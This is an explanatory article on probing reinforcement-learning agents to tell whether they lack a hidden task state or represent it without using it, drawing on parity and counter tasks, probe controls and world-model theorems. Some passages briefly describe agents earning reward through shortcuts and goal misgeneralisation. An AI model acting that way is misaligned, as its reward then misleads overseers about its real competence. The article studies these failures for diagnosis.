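# Telling absent from unused internal representations in reinforcement-learning agents

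## Hidden task state and the agents that must track it

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and sometimes collects a numerical reward. In an example from *Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn* (2019), a cleaning agent's reward is zero most of the time and positive when the agent removes some dust. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training is a search for a policy that brings in as much reward as possible.

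Today the policy is usually a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in an observation as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each possible action. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the inputs at each step, while the weights stay fixed after training. Training by reward means running the agent through many episodes, or complete attempts at the task, and adjusting the weights a little each time so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The developer decides what earns reward but does not specify what the network computes to choose an action.

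When a task depends on a variable, such as whether a customer has already paid, an agent can therefore fail in two ways. Its network may never have learned to represent the variable, or it may represent the variable while the policy still acts badly. The reward can be equally low in both cases, so researchers also examine the network's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a variable from those activations while the network stays fixed.

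### Why an agent needs memory

The question arises mainly because observations often leave out something that matters. The task state is the variable that an agent must know to act well but never observes directly. *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* (2013) describes an agent whose sensors show nearby objects but not its own position, so two places can look identical. The same problem is common in office software, where a "submit" button looks the same whether or not the login three screens earlier succeeded.

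The agent does have its history, meaning all the observations and actions up to the present step. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, therefore define a policy for partially observable tasks as a mapping from histories to actions. In a fully visible task, the policy would need only the current state. Because histories grow with every step, a practical agent has to compress them to a manageable size.

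*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, lists four ways of doing this. The agent can keep a window of its most recent inputs, which is no help once the important event has dropped out of the window. It can keep an explicit estimate of the task state. It can write to an external memory. Or its network can be recurrent, which the survey judges to be probably the most popular solution. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers forward from each step to the next and updates it by a learned rule:

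$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the newest input, $h_{t-1}$ is the memory from the previous step, and $u$ is the part of the network that combines them. The literature calls $h_t$ the "hidden state", but what the agent is trying to track is also a hidden state, so "recurrent memory" is a clearer name. Anything a purely recurrent agent retains from its past has to pass through $h_t$, so $h_t$ is the natural place to probe.

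### States that the history settles, and states that stay uncertain

Some task states can be deduced exactly from the history. For example, anyone who has watched every card leave a deck can name the cards that remain. The only difficulty is remembering the history and deducing the state from it.

Other task states stay uncertain however good the memory is. Imagine a robot that is equally likely to be in room A or room B, with a sensor that reports a window 90% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B. The sensor reports a window. The robot is now in A with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, and no amount of thought about that one reading will improve on the figure. The right summary of the history here is a belief, a probability for each possible state. When the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a new observation $o'$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

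$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum carries the old belief through the environment's movement, with $T$ giving the chance of passing from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$. The factor $O$ then raises the states that fit the new observation and lowers those that do not. (The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.)

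Tasks like this are called partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, a standard reference on POMDPs, applied techniques from operations research to the problem. The belief contains everything in the history that an optimal policy needs. However, updating it requires the true $T$ and $O$, which a learning agent usually lacks, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes computing the belief and the resulting optimal policy as "wildly intractable". Developers mostly train a recurrent network on raw histories instead and hope that something useful forms in its memory.

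This distinction affects how to test what a network represents. When the history determines the task state, a tester can score a probe against the one correct state at each step. But if uncertainty remains, the correct answer is a probability distribution over states, and a probe that often names the wrong state may still be reading a correct belief.

### The parity task

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, built a set of tasks in which the history always determines the state. The agent sees every symbol but must keep track of the state itself. The simplest task to describe is parity, in which the agent receives a sequence of 0s and 1s. The agent picks the symbol at about half of the steps, and the other symbols are drawn at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent is rewarded only at the end of the episode, receiving 1 if the number of 1s is even and 0 if it is odd.

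At each step the agent receives the emitted symbols, a signal for whether the choice is its own, and the number of steps left. It is never given the running count or told that the task involves counting. The task state is a single bit, even or odd. One possible six-step episode runs as follows.

| Step | Who picks | Symbol | 1s so far | Task state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chance | 1 | 1 | odd |
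| 2 | agent | 1 | 2 | even |
| 3 | chance | 0 | 2 | even |
| 4 | chance | 1 | 3 | odd |
| 5 | agent | 0 | 3 | odd |
| 6 | agent | 1 | 4 | even |

The last two columns are for the reader, and the agent doesn't see them. At step 6 the count is three, so the agent must choose 1 to make the total even and win. An agent that has lost track of the count can only guess, which wins half the time.

If chance picks the sixth and last symbol, the result is a coin toss whatever the agent did before. About half of all episodes end that way, so even perfect play wins only three parity episodes in four, and any fair scoring of the agent has to account for this ceiling. A parity agent that keeps the count also gains nothing from its earlier choices, because tracking the state helps only on the last step, when the agent picks the symbol itself.

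Parity belongs to a family of tasks, each of which is a finite automaton. This is a simple machine with a fixed set of states, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the incoming symbol, a starting state and a set of accepting states. The agent earns its reward if the machine stops in an accepting state. In the counter that Allchin calls mod_3, the symbols are the digits of a binary number and the state is the remainder on division by 3. A new digit $d$ takes remainder $r$ to the remainder of $2r + d$, so the digits 1, 0, 1 (the number five) take the state from 0 to 1, then to 2, where it stays. Other tasks require a sequence that ends with a certain pattern, or an authenticate, fetch and submit routine in the right order. One task, based on the checksum rule for the EAN numbers on retail barcodes, has 20 states and ten symbols.

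Allchin knows the automaton, and therefore knows the true state at every step and the best reward any policy could achieve. Few test beds provide both. The agents are small. A standard one has 128 numbers of recurrent memory and about 63,000 weights, and trains on about 384,000 episodes of 4 to 32 symbols each. Allchin then also tests it on episodes of up to 128 symbols.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* is a preprint by Allchin, who is listed as an independent researcher, and its results come from one person's code and runs. Allchin has released the code and discloses that OpenAI's GPT-5 series models helped with the hypotheses, experimental design, programming, proofs and text. Allchin also states that every number was checked against the run outputs. The results may be correct, but they carry less weight than findings that other groups have repeated.

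### Four combinations of reward and representation

Agents fall into four groups, depending on whether they earn good reward and whether the probe finds the state encoded. Allchin's largest experiment, which used 153 newly generated random automata with five training runs on each, has examples of all four. The state counts as encoded here if the probe, averaged over the five runs, achieved at least half of the greatest possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. Reward counts as good if it reached 85% of the best achievable.

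| | State encoded | State missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reward** | 26 automata | 2 automata |
| **Poor reward** | 21 automata | 104 automata |

"Missing" is shorthand for a probe reading below the threshold. The proportions are weak evidence about tasks in general, because Allchin deliberately oversampled automata that looked hard in advance. Of the 153 automata, 65 belong to a class that makes up only about 1% of suitable random automata.

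Developers hope for an agent that gets good reward and encodes the task state. An agent that gets good reward without encoding the state has presumably found a shortcut that works under its training conditions, and it may fail when a workflow becomes longer or noisier. People in AI safety tend to worry about this case, but it was rare in this experiment, occurring in 2 of 153 automata.

Most of the failures were simpler, with poor reward and no readable task state. Allchin uses the term perception gap when the trained agent's probe stays below the threshold although the same kind of network could represent the task state. The term also covers the two high-reward cases. The name is slightly misleading, since these agents receive every symbol but lack the running summary. In a planning gap, the probe can read the task state but reward is still well below the optimum. A probe alone cannot show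 whether the policy uses the state, so the label leaves that question open.

Two of Allchin's tasks show why a developer would want to know whether an agent lacks a representation of the task state or has one but doesn't use it. On the barcode checksum, the agent reached 18% of the best achievable reward, and the probe beat guessing by only 3 percentage points. On a task where the sequence must end with 1000, the agent reached 41% of the best reward, but the probe beat guessing by 62 points. The obvious fix for the barcode agent is to get the state into the network through more informative observations or an additional training target. For the other agent, that would mostly add information the network already contains, so it makes more sense to work on how the policy explores, how long it trains, and how it assigns credit for late rewards to earlier actions.

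There is some evidence that the two failures respond to different repairs. Allchin also trained agents with direct supervision on the true state alongside the reward. Judging by how the preprint sorts its 15 main tasks, this supervision raised normalised reward by at least 0.20 on the barcode checksum and by less than 0.20 on the 1000 task, where the shortfall was 0.59. However, Allchin notes that improving either the representation or the policy can help with both failures.

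A repair can also raise reward without improving the representation as much. On the counter for remainders of 5, Allchin tried two changes. The first added a channel that revealed the true state at about one step in ten and showed noise otherwise. Reward rose from 0.50 of the optimum to 0.90, and the probe's lead over guessing rose from roughly 15 points to 38. The second gave the agent an extra symbol that leaves the counter unchanged, so that the agent could stay in an accepting state once it got there. Reward rose to 0.89, so a developer who looked only at reward would have rated the two changes as equals, but the probe's lead rose only to 27 points. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because an agent that keeps the counter in one state makes guessing easier and leaves the probe less to gain. The starting reward of 0.50 is also uncertain, because it comes from only three training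 runs, and five runs of the same task elsewhere in the preprint averaged 0.72.

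## What reward shortfalls can and cannot show

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the highest rate possible. Allchin therefore divides an agent's success rate by the best rate any policy could achieve on the same task. The result, oracle-normalised reward, is 1 for an optimal agent, and the reward gap is the shortfall from 1. For example, an optimal agent wins only 75% of parity episodes, so an agent that wins 60% has a normalised reward of 0.80 and a reward gap of 0.20.

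A tester who can only observe an agent's behavior can also measure the out-of-distribution reward drop, which is the fall in reward under conditions unlike those in training. Allchin measures it on episodes of 65 to 128 symbols, more than twice as long as any in training.

### Computing the best achievable reward

The calculation works backwards from the end of the episode. Let $V(q, r)$ be the probability of winning from state $q$ with $r$ symbols still to come, if the agent plays perfectly whenever it has the choice. With no symbols left, $V$ is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. Each earlier value follows from the later ones:

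$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1) + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1)$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the agent picks the symbol, $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that symbol $a$ leads to, and $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols. The agent picks the best symbol on its own turn, which gives the maximum, and every symbol is equally likely on a chance turn, which gives the average.

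For parity with half the steps controlled, $c$ is 0.5. With one symbol left, one choice makes the count even, worth 1, and the other makes it odd, worth 0. This is true whether the count is now even or odd, so both states are worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With two symbols left, both choices lead to a state worth 0.75, so the maximum and the average are both 0.75. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the value is 0.75 for any length. Random play replaces the maximum with another average and wins 0.50 of the time, a normalised score of 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67.

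A parity agent that scores 0.67 does no better than random play. The score for random play differs between tasks. On the counter for remainders of 3 it is 0.48, so a score of 0.60 is better than random on that task but worse than random on parity.

The recursion also matters more for the remainder counter than for parity. With one symbol left, remainders 0 and 1 are each worth 0.75, because each has a digit that leads to 0. Remainder 2 is worth nothing, because neither digit leads from it to 0. With two symbols left, remainder 0 is still worth 0.75, but remainders 1 and 2 are worth only 0.56. An agent that knows the remainder can use its early turns to steer towards more valuable remainders, which no parity agent can do.

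### Two agents with the same score

We can build two parity agents by hand. The forgetful agent has no memory of earlier symbols and picks 0 and 1 with equal probability on every turn. The counting agent's network stores, without error, whether the count is even or odd, but its output layer gives that stored number no weight, and it also picks 0 and 1 with equal probability.

Both agents win half their episodes and score 0.67, whether an episode has 6 symbols or 128. Both have a reward gap of 0.33 and no out-of-distribution drop. A probe would read the parity perfectly from the counting agent's memory but do no better than guessing on the forgetful agent's.

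Trained agents can come close to either lacking a representation or having one without using it. When Allchin trained parity agents with A2C, a fairly weak reinforcement-learning algorithm, they scored 0.66 and the probe beat guessing by only a point or two. With five times as much training, they scored 0.67. Allchin separately trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a counter that tracks remainders after division by 7. Late in one run, its reward had fallen to 0.06 of the optimum, below random play. A probe still identified the remainder with 78% accuracy, averaged over the possible remainders, where guessing would give 14% to 20%.

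### Why behaviour cannot rule out an unused variable

The hand-built pair is one case of a general argument, which has four premises.

1. A policy network consists of an encoder, which turns the history into activations, and a read-out, which turns the activations into action probabilities.
2. Take any variable that a network could compute from the history. A second network can have the same encoder plus one extra number that holds this variable, and a read-out that ignores the extra number.
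3. The two networks then give the same action probabilities after every possible history.
4. The result of a behavioural test depends on the agent only through its actions.

In symbols, the original policy is $\pi(a \mid h) = g(e(h))$, with encoder $e$ and read-out $g$. The second network has encoder $e'(h) = (e(h), z(h))$, where $z$ is the added variable, and read-out $g'(x, z) = g(x)$. Both networks therefore have the same policy, and every behavioural test has the same distribution of results for both, however many environments it covers. So no behavioural test can show that a network lacks the variable.

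The second premise is the easiest to attack. A network of fixed size may have no room for the extra number, though one more bit takes up little of a memory of 128 numbers. A more serious objection is that training by reward does not favor storing a number that changes no action. The argument shows only that such networks are possible, and how often they occur is an empirical question. But a network may still store an unused variable because it learned the variable from text before reward training, because the developer added a prediction target, or because the policy used the variable earlier in training. The argument also covers only networks whose weights stay fixed. Further training could distinguish the two networks, because an agent that already stores the parity only has to learn to use it.

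Behaviour can, however, show that information is present. Suppose a tester holds the current observation fixed, changes only the variable, and finds that the action probabilities change. The read-out received the same observation both times, so the difference must have come from the network's memory. Information theory gives the same result as an inequality:

$$I(A; Z \mid O) \le I(M; Z \mid O)$$

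The left side is how much the action $A$ reveals about the variable $Z$ once the observation $O$ is known, and the right side is the same quantity for the memory $M$. The agent computes its action from $M$ and $O$, perhaps with some added randomness, so the action can't contain more information about $Z$ than $M$ and $O$ together do.

The tester's conclusions depend on how carefully the comparison isolates the variable. In the parity task, an agent could remember one chance symbol and play the same symbol later, which cancels the first symbol's effect on the parity. Allchin points out that this requires the agent only to remember recent symbols, not to keep a running parity. If a tester compared two histories that differed only in that chance symbol, both the parity and the agent's action would differ, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the agent tracks parity. A sound comparison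 uses many histories and balances the recent symbols across even and odd counts. Even then, the network may hold the information in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

### How closely reward followed the probe

Allchin tested whether unused variables are so rare that reward is a good guide anyway, and found only a weak relationship between behavioural shortfalls and probe readings across the main suite of tasks. Allchin compared the reward gap and the out-of-distribution drop with the probe gap, which is how much better the probe does than always guessing the most common state. As expected, larger shortfalls tended to go with weaker probe readings. The rank correlation with the probe gap was −0.29 for the reward gap and −0.25 for the out-of-distribution drop, on a scale where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

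The problem is clearer in the tasks with poor reward. On nine of them, the reward gap was at least 0.25, so the agent was clearly underperforming. But their probe gaps ranged from 0.03, on the barcode checksum, to 0.65, on a task where the sequence must end with 101.

The correlations come from a suite of only 15 tasks, and two of those, the counter for remainders of 7 and a divisibility rule that Allchin recovered from code, are the same automaton. With 15 points, a rough 95% interval around −0.29 runs from about −0.70 to +0.26, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. The probe gap is also hard to compare across tasks. Guessing is right about half the time when a state has two equally common values and much less often when it has seven, which leaves the probe more room to improve. The range from 0.03 to 0.65 is more convincing, because two clear cases are enough to show that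 similar reward failures can accompany very different probe readings.

Reward seems more useful in Allchin's larger experiment, which used 153 random automata. Guessing "encoded" after good reward and "missing" after poor reward would have been right 85% of the time. One likely reason is that Allchin kept only automata on which the best policy beat random play by more than 0.08, which removed tasks that an agent could do well on by acting randomly. On a task with an easy shortcut, good reward would be weaker evidence that the state is encoded. Even in this experiment, poor reward was less conclusive than good reward, since the state was encoded in about one in six of the poor-reward cases.

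### What a drop under new conditions can mean

An agent that relies on a shortcut should fail when the shortcut stops working, but several different faults produce the same out-of-distribution drop. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) analyses agents that sort their histories into a limited number of internal states and choose actions from those states alone. It identifies four sources of error. The last column of the table below is an inference from the paper's definitions.

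| Source of error | What goes wrong | Can the agent's memory still hold the needed distinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-merging | Histories that call for different actions end up in the same internal state | No |
| Too little training | The agent has not learned enough about some of its internal states | Yes |
| Unfamiliar states | The test leads to internal states that the agent rarely or never reached in training | Yes |
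| Changed task | The internal states have different consequences at test, so the best policy from training is no longer the best | Yes |

The main theorem limits the reward an agent loses at test to at most the sum of two errors, one from merging histories and one from the differences between training and test. A tester cannot use the theorem to work out which error caused a measured drop.

Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate the trade-off with a version of the children's game "hot and cold". An agent moves on an endless grid and is told only whether its last step took it closer to the goal or farther away. Its policy is based on episodes that start within three steps of the goal and is tested from other distances. They computed the policies by enumerating the possible histories, so lack of training could not explain any failure. Policies that remembered only the last one or two steps did much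 worse than policies that remembered four. But their analysis predicts that a longer memory eventually hurts, because it divides experience into more internal states than training covers. A reward shortfall can therefore result from a memory that is too short or too long.

The analysis assumes that an agent sorts its histories the same way during training and at test. A real network may keep an accurate count for 30 symbols but lose it after 60, so the variable is present in one setting and missing in the other. When Allchin trained a transformer to predict parity directly, its accuracy on episodes longer than those in training was 0.54, about chance. Reward can also fall because of goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent remains competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

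The absence of a drop in score also proves little. If a parity agent already plays at random, its score can barely fall on longer episodes, so it looks stable.

### What richer behavioural tests add

Total reward is a fairly crude measurement, and better behavioural tests could reveal much more. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, quantifies the fixed-observation comparison. A policy has behavioural dependency if its action probabilities differ between two internal states while the observation stays the same. To measure this, the tester gives the agent two different opening experiences in separate runs, shows it the same observation after each, and adds up the absolute differences between the action probabilities. This sum, the behavioural distance, ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for no overlap.

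Galozy proves that a small distance limits how robust an agent can be. Suppose a task has two hidden modes that call for different actions, and a wrong action costs at least $\Delta$. An agent with distance 0 behaves identically in both modes. Its probabilities for the two correct actions add up to at most 1, so in at least one mode it acts correctly no more than half the time. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the return under the least favourable mix of modes is at most

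$$V_{\max} - \frac{\Delta}{2}(1-\epsilon)$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the best possible return. This limit is looser than it needs to be, and it excludes nothing once the distance reaches 1. A total difference of $\epsilon$ allows a difference of at most $\epsilon/2$ on any single action, so the same proof works with $\epsilon/2$ in place of $\epsilon$.

In Galozy's grid experiment, an agent can take a short detour to learn which of two goals will give a reward. A shortcut policy ignores this information and always goes to the same goal, so its behavioural distance is 0. Its return was high when that goal was rewarded in 90% of episodes, but much lower when the proportion fell to 10%. A policy that used the information did well in both settings. The shortcut policy's weakness was therefore not visible from its return under the common conditions, but it was clear from its behavioural distance.

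But a behavioural distance of zero, like a low reward, can mean either that the network does not hold the mode or that the read-out ignores it. In another experiment, Galozy trained recurrent agents to use the mode until their behavioural distance exceeded 1.90, and then continued training with one mode in 98% of episodes. The distance fell to about 1.37, while the return in the common mode stayed close to optimal. To find out whether the memory had also changed, Galozy had to examine the network's activations, which had moved closer together for the two modes.

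Reward is also more informative when the tester knows what simpler policies could earn. Allchin therefore computes finite-memory ceilings, each the best reward available to a policy that sees only the last $m$ symbols. The figures below are for the remainder-of-7 counter with 8-symbol episodes, in which the agent picks 80% of the symbols.

| What the policy can use | Best reward, as a share of the optimum |
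|---|---|
| Nothing (random play) | 0.18 |
| Last symbol | 0.71 |
| Last 2 symbols | 0.76 |
| Last 4 symbols | 0.96 |
| Full task state | 1.00 |

An agent that reliably scores 0.85 must remember more than two symbols. An agent can score 0.70 by remembering a single symbol, but a tester who didn't know the ceilings might take that score as a sign that the agent mostly tracks the remainder.

The highest ceilings are too close together to be of much practical use. The best policy wins about 80% of these episodes, so by a rough calculation it takes at least 600 test episodes to distinguish 0.96 from 1.00. Beating the four-symbol ceiling also wouldn't establish what the agent remembers, since it could store all eight symbols and never compute a remainder. And a network can encode the state perfectly yet score below a ceiling, as the counting agent showed for parity.

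### Theorems that infer knowledge from competence

The most ambitious results of this kind deduce what an agent knows from how well it performs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves, under three groups of assumptions, that a sufficiently general agent must have learned how its environment works.

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change.
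- The agent sees the full state. Given a history and a stated goal, it always chooses the same action.
- The agent can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ subgoals in order, or any choice between such sequences. On each goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the agent can estimate the probability $P$ of any transition between states, with an error no larger than

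$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 subgoals, we can estimate a transition probability of 0.5 from its choices to within about 0.11. Goals with more subgoals give tighter estimates.

In the proof, a tester offers the agent a choice between two bets. To win the first, the agent must start with action $a$ and then see a certain transition happen at most $k$ times in a fixed number of attempts. To win the second, it must start with action $b$ and see the transition happen more than $k$ times. A competent agent's first action shows which outcome is more likely. The tester repeats the choice with different values of $k$ to find where the agent switches, which gives the transition probability. In a small simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with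 low average error even though the agents failed completely on some goals.

The theorem recovers a world model consisting of transition probabilities, while a parity agent needs to know which state it is in now. Allchin's agents also have a single goal and cannot see the state, so they do not meet the theorem's assumptions. Generality must also include planning ahead, because Richens and colleagues show that an agent that is optimal only on goals for the next step need not know the transition probabilities.

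*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half, and to environments that the agent observes only in part. The limit on $\delta$ is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets can achieve half the best success rate and reveal nothing. Even so, the proof does not require the agent to track a hidden state. After its first action, an optimal agent can move at random, so the result holds even when every state looks the same. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead of underlying states, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

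*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to the question of hidden task states. Its theorems concern predictive states, which summarise a history by the probabilities it implies for future observations under different actions. They show that an agent with low average losses on a suitable range of bets must have a memory that separates histories with different predictive states, since merging them would reduce its reward. Even perfect choices on fair bets do not generally let a tester recover the predictive state, so the paper uses bets with varying thresholds.

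All three results assume that the agent succeeds. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn a world model and still act badly because of planning errors, and that probing might then find knowledge their method misses. Allchin's barcode agent earns 18% of the best achievable reward on its only goal, so none of these theorems applies to it. A tester therefore has to examine the activations to find out whether its network holds the running checksum.

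## What it means to say a network encodes a variable

Saying that a network "holds" or "encodes" the parity can mean that its activations contain enough information to work out the parity, that a simple read-out can extract the parity from them, or that the network computed the parity instead of just passing on its input. Each claim needs its own evidence, and none implies that the policy uses the parity to choose an action.

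### Information, read-out and computation

Mutual information measures how much the activations $M$ reduce uncertainty about a variable $Z$:

$$I(Z;M) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid M)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$, in bits, before seeing the activations $M$, and $H(Z \mid M)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. If $Z$ is parity, and even and odd are equally common, then $H(Z)$ is one bit. If the activations determine the parity, $H(Z \mid M)$ is zero, so the mutual information is one bit.

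This standard is too weak to be much use. A text file that lists the symbols so far also has one bit of mutual information with the parity, because anyone can count the 1s in it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) makes the same point about BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into lists of numbers. If no two sentences produce the same numbers, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, so BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A recurrent network with random weights will also usually give different histories different memories, at least until rounding merges them, so it can carry the whole bit of parity without having learned anything.

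Probe accuracy on new data is a stricter standard. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible state and picks the state with the largest sum. Suppose we apply one directly to a text file with two symbols. The even cases are 00 and 11, and the odd cases are 01 and 10. If we plot the four cases as the corners of a square, no straight line separates even from odd, so the probe gets at most three of them right. On long files it does little better than guessing. If a linear probe can read the parity accurately from an agent's memory after many symbols, something between the input and the memory must have computed it.

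For other variables, a linear probe succeeds on the input alone. A binary number is even exactly when its last digit is 0, so in Allchin's counter for remainders of 2, the state is just the latest symbol. A network that only copied each symbol into its memory would get a perfect probe score. A tester can check for this by fitting the same probe to the last few symbols and measuring how much better it does on the activations. Pimentel and colleagues similarly compared BERT with a list of numbers for each word that stays the same in every sentence. They estimated that BERT had the advantage in labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on in only five of eleven languages, which suggests that the word alone already supplied most of the answer.

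Copying could also affect probe results for the agents that Allchin gave a channel revealing the true state on about one step in ten. On those steps, a probe may be recovering the state the network was just given. Results from the steps in between are better evidence, because there the network has to update the last state it received.

### Training and scoring a probe

Allchin's procedure is typical.

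1. Freeze the trained agent and run it on new episodes. Allchin uses lengths of 16, 32 and 64 symbols, with 60 to 150 episodes of each, which comes to between about 6,700 and 16,800 steps.
2. At every step, save the activations along with the true state, which the tester gets by running the automaton on the same symbols.
3. Put 70% of the episodes in a training set and 30% in a test set, and keep each episode whole.
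4. Fit the probe to the training set.
5. Measure the probe gap on the test set.

Splitting by episode matters because the memory at step 21 is often close to the memory at step 20. If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe could do well by recognising the episode.

A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$ from the activations $h$, where $A$ has one row of weights per state, $b$ has one constant per state, and softmax rescales the sums into probabilities. For parity and a memory of 128 numbers, the probe has only 258 adjustable numbers.

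The probe gap has a different maximum on each task, so Allchin also divides it by that maximum:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}$$

"Majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Suppose the probe is right on 80% of test steps and the most common state accounts for 60% of them. The gap between them is 0.20 and a perfect probe would have a gap of 0.40, so recovery is 0.5. With seven equally common states, the same gap of 0.20 would give a recovery of 0.23.

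Recovery counts every step equally, so a probe can score fairly well while misclassifying the rare states. Allchin therefore also reports balanced accuracy, which computes the probe's accuracy separately for each state and then averages the results.

### Untrained networks can pass

A good probe score does not show that training put the variable in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer had 96.6% accuracy. Accuracy was still 96.3% when they replaced ELMo's trained recurrent layers with an untrained network.

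Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* why a linear probe can recover a variable from a network with random weights. A wide random network computes many different functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth target. In their simulation, the input was a scrambled version of two hidden numbers, and a linear probe on about 100 random units recovered both numbers almost perfectly.

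The obvious control is to run the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture and report the difference. For an agent built on a pretrained language model, the right comparison is that model before reward training, since it may already represent part of the state.

Running parity is less vulnerable to this problem than a smooth function of the current input. The probe barely beat guessing on Allchin's A2C-trained parity agents. These aren't strictly untrained networks, but the result suggests that a probe can't recover parity from just any 128 loosely organised numbers.

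Kutluozen and colleagues also propose three tests that go beyond the probe. The first reverses the probe by predicting the activations from the variables, and measures how much of the activations' variation the variables explain. This share was about 0.2 in a random network with 1,024 units, 0.78 in trained networks, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights, although the ordinary probe was perfect in both random and trained networks. The second checks whether the directions in which the activations vary most follow the variables. The third fits a probe under one condition and applies it under another, which for a parity agent might mean fitting on short episodes and testing on long ones.

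These tests are strict because they measure whether the variables dominate the activations, and an agent's memory also has to track other things, such as the number of steps left. A parity bit could take up a small share of the memory and still determine the agent's last move. Kutluozen and colleagues also acknowledge that a network could score low even if it encoded a variable faithfully along a curve.

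### A probe can do the work itself

Allchin trained a recurrent network to predict the true state from the symbols, and it reached an accuracy of 1.00. If we used that network as a probe on the text file, it would compute the parity perfectly, even though the file contains no count. A probe's success is therefore weaker evidence about the activations when the probe can compute more itself.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "run" as a preposition. Representing these labels would not help a language model predict text, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows their results, in per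 cent, for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost anything about a word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo organises parts of speech. Selectivity also differs between the networks that looked alike above: with a linear probe, it was 31.4 for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. This suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words in the untrained network.

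Control labels need to match the shortcut a tester is worried about. For parity, a tester could give each pattern of the last four symbols a fixed random label. If the probe learns those labels as well as it learns the parity, it may be memorising recent symbols. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for position. Position also matters for Allchin's agents, because they always receive the number of steps left. The paper's probes predict whether patching, which copies an activation from one run of a language model into another, will have the desired effect. In one control, all activations at the same position share a random label, so a probe can learn the labels only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they used more than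 position.

Some researchers reject the premise of control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a probe's errors can only make it underestimate mutual information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, when knowing a language involves a lot of memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, because its own probe scored 74% on them although other evidence suggested that it was selective. If the activations make each word easy to identify, they are partly responsible for that success.

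Pimentel and colleagues are right about how much information the activations contain, but the text file example shows why that is the wrong question to ask about an agent. They recommend developing a precise measure of how easy a variable is to extract. Until there is one, selectivity is a useful warning. Low selectivity means that we cannot tell what the probe has exploited, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it in a review of the field, so it does not show that the variable is missing.

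### Uneven visits to states

An agent's own behaviour determines which states the probe is tested on. On the counter for remainders of 5, the agent wins if it ends on remainder 0, and the digit 0 leaves that remainder unchanged. An agent that reaches remainder 0 should therefore keep playing 0. A run of recent 0s is then a good sign that the remainder is 0, so a probe can score well by reading recent symbols from the memory, even if the network never computes the remainder. If all five remainders were equally common and the symbols were random, the recent symbols alone would not help predict the remainder.

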